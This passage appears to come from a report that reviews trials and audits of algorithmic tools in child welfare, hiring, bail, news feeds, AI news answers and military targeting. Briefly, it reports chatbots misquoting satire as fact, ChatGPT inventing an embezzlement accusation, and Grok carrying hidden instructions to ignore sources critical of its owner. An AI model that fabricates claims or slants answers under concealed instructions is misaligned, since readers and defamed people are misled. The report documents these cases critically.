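Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the social workers had produced. They combined six kinds of visit that doctors associate with abuse or neglect into one index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations in households with the score available. For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21%, or about one fewer for every 30 children.

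These results are encouraging but fragile. Chance would produce a change in the index at least that large about one time in twenty (p = 0.046), and the evidence for a fall in injuries is weaker (p = 0.068). The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. Much of the benefit seems to come from the most severely harmed 1% of children. If the two groups were the same size, roughly 35 of these children would be in the group without the score and 14 in the group with it.

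Teams that saw the score investigated more of the children who later turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who were fine. Surprisingly, they did this without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of the past let them spend more of the discussion on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have done worse than the teams did with it. This account of how the score helped is plausible but needs testing elsewhere. A trial of a similar tool in another agency was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to show effects on children's health.

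Many people oppose such tools because they fear discrimination. In Colorado, the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a software error, which they corrected.

The change in investigations was more striking. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. However, only 170 of the children were Black, so these figures are based on groups of a few dozen.

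### Job interviews by a voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. From 70,884 applications, they randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

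The voice agent is a borderline case of a non-agentic system. It talks directly to applicants and chooses its own follow-up questions, and Jabarian and Henkel call it an AI agent. But it follows a fixed interview guide, and someone else judges the resulting conversation. The trial therefore tests whether a machine can gather information better than the people who usually do it, not whether it can pick the right candidate.

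AI interviews raised the share of applicants who received offers from 8.70% to 9.73%, an increase of 12%, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay a month. In their updated working paper of September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%.

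Recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews as outsiders, but the only human-led interviews they reviewed were their own. Some of the higher marks might come from that difference. It is unlikely to explain everything, because among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay a month.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, so the company may have saved less work than it seems. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the trial ended.

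### Why simulated gains shrink

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court that always followed their model, but real courts give a score to a judge, who may not follow it. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA reduced disagreement between the two from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a fall of less than a fifth. If New York's judges had moved only that far towards the model, and had done so in typical cases, the simulated 24.7% fall in missed court dates would have been about 4.6%. Where 18% of defendants miss court, as in Dane County, a fall of that size would lower the rate by less than one percentage point. A trial the size of the one Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed could not distinguish such a small change from chance, so its null result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

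Shrinkage would matter less if people overrode a model mainly when it was wrong. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this for bail decisions in a 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* paper. They compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone could not make a judge look worse. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. A court could gain a lot by identifying the 10%, though telling the rest to defer to the algorithm would be hard to reconcile with judicial independence.

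Some overrides lower the score in a simulation that counts only the outcome the model predicts, but they are not mistakes, because the person also has other goals. Virginia's judges cared about culpability as well as reoffending. Colorado's social workers had to consider whether a visit would help and whether the law allowed one, neither of which follows from a forecast of foster care.

Institutions may also change other policies when they adopt a tool. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after adopting the PSA and saw no increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed its bail policies at the same time and had already been using another risk score, so the results can't be attributed to the PSA alone. A tool's effect can also depend on the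 threshold the deployer sets for flagging people. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond differently once a tool flags more people than they can handle, and in its simulations the same tool improves decisions by different amounts at different thresholds.

Few institutions wait for the evidence before adopting a tool widely. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published the final report on the trial four years after that date.

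### When the human baseline favours the system

These trials suggest that a fallible system helps most when it supplies something the people lack. Colorado's teams knew the allegation but had little time to digest the history, which the score summarized in one number. The recruitment company had many interviewers asking the same questions with varying thoroughness, and Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the gain to the machine's consistency. In Dane County, the judge held a hearing, already released most people and made fewer needless bail orders than the PSA would have, so the score had less to add. Utah's judges were so much stricter that the same score moved their decisions towards release.

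An improvement on average can still leave some people much worse off. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 10% of 1,000 harmless defendants, regardless of their arrest records. A new score cuts the rate to 5% for 900 of them but raises it to 35% for the other 100, who have old arrests that never led to a conviction.

| Harmless defendants | Wrongly jailed before | Wrongly jailed with the score |
|---|---|---|
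| 900 with ordinary records | 90 | 45 |
| 100 with old arrests | 10 | 35 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

The court jails 20 fewer innocent people, and a trial would rightly report a success. Only someone who checked old arrests would see that the risk for that group had more than tripled. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an audit of a public employment service, which covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Groups did equally well overall, but there were disparities at particular ages and salaries and for particular combinations of characteristics.

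In the interview trial, using the AI led to about 100 extra offers per 10,000 applicants. About 5% of applicants refused to talk to it, and it had technical trouble in 7% of interviews. The average includes these applicants, so the gain is a net one, but the extra offers mostly went to other applicants.

Trials can also understate error amplification. If researchers randomize each decision separately, a person's misleading score will be shown in only about half of the decisions about them. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in the same group when new reports came in, and the Utah trial did the same for defendants. Neither design captures the effects of many institutions sharing a tool, such as systemic rejection.

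## Experiments and audits on news feeds and AI news answers

Social media companies run field trials constantly, because they can give a random sample of users a different feed at almost no cost. They seldom publish the results, so most of what outsiders know about the political effects of feeds comes from one large collaboration with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and from researchers who found ways to test Twitter, now called X, without its help. AI assistants that answer questions about the news are newer. Journalists have checked how good the answers are, but much less is known about how they affect readers.

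### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. When someone opens the app, software collects candidate posts and estimates how likely that person is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability (*p*) by a weight (*w*), adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). That month, Twitter published the weight it gave each kind. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5.

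Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a political insult, the chances are 4% and 2%. (These probabilities are invented.)

| | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.118 | 0.290 |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.055 | 0.040 |

The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both rows, but changing one weight moves the insult from first place to second. The new weight applies to everyone's feed at once, so whoever sets it influences what millions of people read without writing or deleting any posts.

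In 2021 the Washington Post reported, from internal documents, that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts in the news feed. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

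Milli and colleagues tested what engagement ranking adds to a feed beyond the user's choice of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed through a browser extension, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side (by 0.17 standard deviations).

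Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. In Twitter's own trials, people spent more time on the ranked feed. High engagement is therefore poor evidence that users want the political tweets the ranked feed shows them.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards political opponents stayed about the same. The result may partly reflect the small pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement.

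### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether a feed changes users' politics, which ratings of single tweets cannot show. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), they moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

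People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Companion experiments on Facebook that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts did not affect attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

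Critics later pointed out that Meta had changed the ranked feed during the experiment, taking emergency measures after the November 2020 vote to limit false claims of electoral fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group was using, by about a quarter. The ranked feed therefore looked better compared with the chronological one than it would have at other times.

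This objection mostly concerns the finding about untrustworthy content, but it also limits the finding about attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so it can't show that the usual version has no effect on attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its ranked feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

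| At the end of the experiment | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
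| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the ranked feed moved people's political opinions to the right, but turning it off had no detectable effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held views much like those of people who had used it all along.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts 3% more often. It showed posts from political activists 27% more often and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. Someone who later turns ranking off therefore still sees much of the content it introduced. This could also explain why Meta's users didn't change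 their minds when they lost the ranked feed.

The evidence for the effect of switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had been on the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants, and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured difference, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

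A smaller experiment changed specific posts instead of the whole ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down some participants' feeds and showed other participants more of them.

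Piccardi and colleagues measured affective polarization, which means hostility towards supporters of the other party, by asking people how warmly they felt about those supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American society, but both shifts are small and were measured within days, and the uncertainty range for the 2.1-point increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06.

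One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings moved by nearly the same amount. Adding a hostile post may affect people more than removing one, or the true effects may differ in size and look alike by chance. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not detectably in the survey afterwards. Neither version of the feed significantly changed how much people used X, which suggests that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

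### Why the experiments disagree

| | Change to the feed | Length | Changed | Did not detectably change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | 3 months | Content seen, time spent | Political attitudes, polarization |
| X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | Opinions on current issues, when switched on | Party loyalty, polarization |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party | Use of the platform |

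The Meta and *Nature* results conflict less than they appear to. Both teams found that switching ranking off did not change attitudes, and neither found an effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect when they switched ranking on and asked about current issues, which the Meta researchers did not do. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to shift than political identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

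The platforms and periods also differed. People use X for politics more than they use other social networks for it, and its algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative posts. Facebook's users were in the middle of a presidential campaign, when a different feed for seven weeks or three months was only part of what they were hearing.

The 2024 polarization result is harder to reconcile with the others. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political material, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to matter most. They also surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they would have caught a short-lived effect. Their experiment is good evidence that a feed's designer can affect how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't show that X's ordinary algorithm makes them more hostile, because the control groups were using that algorithm.

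Ranking could have a larger effect than any of these experiments measure, because it may also change what people post. If politicians and journalists learn that angry posts reach more people, they will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds as well. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds doesn't change what everyone else posts. Testing this would require changing the algorithm for entire communities, which only the platforms can do.

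### Errors in AI answers about the news

Unlike a news feed, which ranks other people's posts, an AI assistant writes its own account of the news. The largest test of such accounts is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 standard questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

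They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31%. Some answers had no sources, and others cited pages that did not support the claims. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

| | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
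| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant problem. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented a satirical radio segment as fact and misquoted it. The link it gave for the segment led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

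The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed stories. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

A missing link could count as a significant problem, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. The reviewers also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, which gave them some reason to be strict. Most importantly, the study has no human baseline. If the same journalists had applied the same criteria to ordinary news articles, or to what people remember after reading one, they would also have found problems, but nobody knows how many.

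In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The companies have replaced their models several times since then, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rates. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

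In a newer audit, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found in September 2026 that chatbots were giving users content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). More accurate quotation would not fix this, because the problem is the use of propaganda outlets as sources.

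So far, few people depend on these answers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey in dozens of countries, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Of those who use AI chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them.

Readers could catch some errors by opening the original article. In the countries where the survey asked about this, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they often or always click through from a chatbot to the article, which is roughly four in ten of those users. The figure for search engines was 19% of all respondents, and the gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. People may overstate how often they click.

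### How few companies rank and summarise the news

Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reproduces a chart of eight networks that people use for news. Meta owns four of them (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger), and Google owns YouTube. Google also runs the dominant search engine, the AI Overviews that appear above many search results, and Gemini. Copilot, another assistant in the BBC/EBU study, relied largely on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A few companies therefore control much of the ranking and summarising of news, and this concentration is more visible than the one among vendors of hiring software.

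Ownership overstates their influence in some respects. WhatsApp mostly delivers messages that friends and groups choose to send, and people can follow accounts, change settings or go straight to a newspaper's website. Concentrated influence over news also existed before platforms, which did not replace a neutral press. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports a survey in which 70% of respondents thought media owners had undue influence on the news, though this measures suspicion rather than actual interference.

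A slanted newspaper is easier to expose than a slanted news feed, because every reader gets the same front page and rivals can criticise it. Each user sees a different feed, and a company can change the ranking overnight without telling anyone. Researchers can spot such a change only by collecting feeds from many people. EU law requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

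*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that if people rely on similarly trained models, the range of ideas they express in public may narrow even when no single answer is objectionable. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what large numbers of people write or believe with and without the models, because checking answers one at a time would not reveal it.

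### Changes on record and changes that people suspect

Companies openly make some changes that affect what people read. The Reuters Institute reports that Google switches off AI Overviews for many searches about breaking news and shows original reporting instead. Press Gazette links a recovery in the use of Facebook for news to a change that made publishers' content more prominent. Both changes probably helped news organisations, but the companies needed no one's consent to make them and could reverse them just as easily.

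Staff have also changed a system's answers in their owner's favour. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had hidden instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive confirmed this, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said the company had removed the instruction. That May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. These incidents show that one person could alter what a widely used chatbot told the public, but not that Musk ordered either change.

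The evidence about Musk's own posts is more contested. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted his tweets by a factor of 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a tweet by President Biden. Musk denied the boost. Milli and colleagues were collecting feeds that same month, and Musk's was by far the most amplified account in their data. A deliberate boost would produce that result, but an ordinary engagement algorithm might too, because Musk was one of the most followed people on the platform.

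Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the platform. The conservative tilt of X's feed may therefore not be his doing, and conservative posts may just have drawn more engagement. To tell whether someone deliberately tilted the feed, an investigator would need the algorithm's weights, a record of who changed them, and the reasons they gave at the time.

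### Who can correct a false summary

A newspaper can print a correction under the original story. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each person, so there is usually no published page to correct, and a newsroom it misquotes may never find out. Only the company that runs the assistant can change how it answers or contact the people it misinformed.

The newsroom may still lose readers' trust. In BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, and audiences blamed both the AI company and the news brand. A listener who read Gemini's answer about the salute might reasonably have concluded that Radio France had reported satire as news. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained at a UN side event in July 2026 that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences".

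Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required transparency about AI-generated text published to inform the public. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that newsrooms may still use AI, and that they do not have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers then at least have an editor to complain to. The rule probably does little for people who get false information from an AI assistant in a private conversation.

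Lawsuits have not reliably filled that gap. In 2023 ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host, in an answer to a journalist. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist had not believed the accusation.

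## Investigations of AI-supported targeting in war

Armed forces disclose even less about their software than social media companies do. Outsiders learn about AI in targeting mostly from journalists with unnamed sources, groups that count civilian casualties and, since September 2026, a United Nations inquiry that covered a missile strike on an Iranian school. These investigators can usually establish what a strike did, but have much more trouble finding out what the software contributed.

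### What the software does and where people come in

A targeting decision-support system brings together information that used to reach analysts separately, such as drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports. Image-recognition models mark objects that may be vehicles or weapons. Other software combines these detections with existing intelligence and proposes targets for approval. Commanders want to find more targets this way and act on them sooner.

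The Pentagon started the best-known American programme, Project Maven, in 2017. Google left the project the next year after protests, and the data analytics company Palantir took its place, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars. The US military also uses language models. A source told CBS News that the military mainly uses Anthropic's model Claude to sift and summarise intelligence reports. Anthropic's terms require people to make any decision about targets.

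Analysts maintain the databases that the targeting software draws on, and officers check its proposals before a commander approves a strike. In November 2026 governments were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the treaty would not cover systems like Maven, because the UN defines an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects a target and strikes it.

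People can also misjudge an object that a model has detected correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his claim is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people made a fatal mistake about who was inside.

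### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). About 120 of them were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

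Other counts are higher. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* puts the toll at 175 or more, and KEYT reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) also gives the number 168, but includes teachers and other staff in it. Somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children.

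The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal conviction would require a higher standard of proof. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It found the US reckless for aiming at the building without doing everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective. Anzalone (2026) quotes the recklessness finding in *UN Report* but also writes that the US "intentionally targeted" the building, which readers could easily take to mean that someone knew it was a school.

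In *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, Lotz (2026) reports that the UN fact-finding mission asked American officials for information and a meeting and got no response. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The Pentagon opened its own inquiry in March. KEYT reports that the findings went in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Pentagon had not released them by late September, so the public knew them only through leaks. Middle East Eye relays a New York Times report that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

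Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of that account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), identifies the AI system in Bloomberg's account as Maven. Erfan's headline is overstated, because AI is one of four causes listed and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of them.

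| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| A Tomahawk hit the school, and the building was the aim point | The UN mission, from images, video and analysis of the munitions |
| The attack "correlated" with an American strike | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testifying to Congress |
| The target data were out of date | Unnamed people briefed on the inquiry; civil society groups cited by the mission thought it the likeliest explanation |
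| Staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |

### Whether the software or people were decisive

Some evidence supports blaming people for the strike. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from Particle.news, cites CNN reporting that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site after it had become a school. An unnamed official told KEYT that the failures went back years. Cooper said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but that humans approved the strike.

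Old data can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that its maps and databases still showed the embassy at its former address.

AI could still have made the mistake more likely, because it lets a military strike more targets in a day. The Decoder reports that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school. If a command had 200 hours of analysts' time a day, it could spend four hours checking each of 50 proposed targets. If software raised the number to 1,000, each would get 12 minutes. If 1% of the database entries were out of date, the longer list would also contain an average of ten wrong targets a day, up from one every two days, even if the software misidentified nothing.

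The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who specialised in preventing such errors. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that officials said the remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike. According to an earlier Intercept article (2026), an inspector general found that by the end of the 2025 fiscal year the Pentagon had not fully implemented any objective of its plan to reduce civilian harm.

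If the leaks are accurate, the strike would not have happened without the false record, and AI's most likely contribution was to shorten the time people had to notice the error. In the laboratory experiments, people often caught bad advice when they could see evidence against it. In this case, the official record itself was apparently wrong, and the evidence against it was in a note that nobody acted on.

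The military chose the pace, the staffing and the level of checking, so there is not much of a responsibility gap. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said in the organization's *Iran* (2026) that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The military's response includes more AI. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will check target records against public services such as Google Maps and pass discrepancies to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on agentic AI that is a step toward this.

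An automatic comparison with a public map is well suited to this fault, because the map is independent of the military's database. Most of the alarms would probably be false, as with any search for something rare, but a false alarm would only require someone to look at a building again. The check would help only if somebody had the time to do so and the authority to delay the strike.

### American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

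A single strike cannot show whether AI targeting raises or lowers civilian harm in general. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, Maven arrived at an airbase there. Airwars records alleged strikes and gives a minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny reports Airwars's figures for the two years on either side (the deaths per strike are calculated from them).

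| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for roughly 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could also be due to chance, which would produce a difference of that size about a quarter of the time with this few strikes.

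American policy changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

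The escalation apparently began in 2017, after the rules changed but before Maven arrived about nine months later, as would be expected if policy was the main cause. US Africa Command's own counts rose from about 15 strikes in 2016 to 35 in 2017, nearly all of them before Maven, and then to 47 and 63 in the next two years. Maven may have helped to sustain the increase, but it can't have started it. Splitting Airwars' "before" period at March 2017 would help to separate the two causes, though each part would contain only a few dozen strikes.

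Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that nobody can establish AI's role in enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the order of events, but readers could easily take it as a causal claim. The investigation's more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia is better supported.

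### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of an AI system that singles out people, rather than buildings or vehicles, is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in Israel's war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked 37,000 people.

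According to these sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90% had been marked correctly. It then approved the system for wide use. Those marked wrongly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The false positive rate was low, at about one in 600 residents who were not militants, but it applied to a large population.

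One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, this check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The two accounts conflict less on this last point than they seem to, because officers could use such a database as a target list.

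Abraham's sources say the Israeli army uses machine learning to find militants, but the army denies it. The Guardian found some support for the sources' account. It reported that the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit had described such a tool at a conference in 2023, while stressing that people made the decisions.

The six officers' testimony also suggests that misidentification may not have been the main danger. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a claim the army also disputed. The New York Times later reported an order from October 2023 that allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

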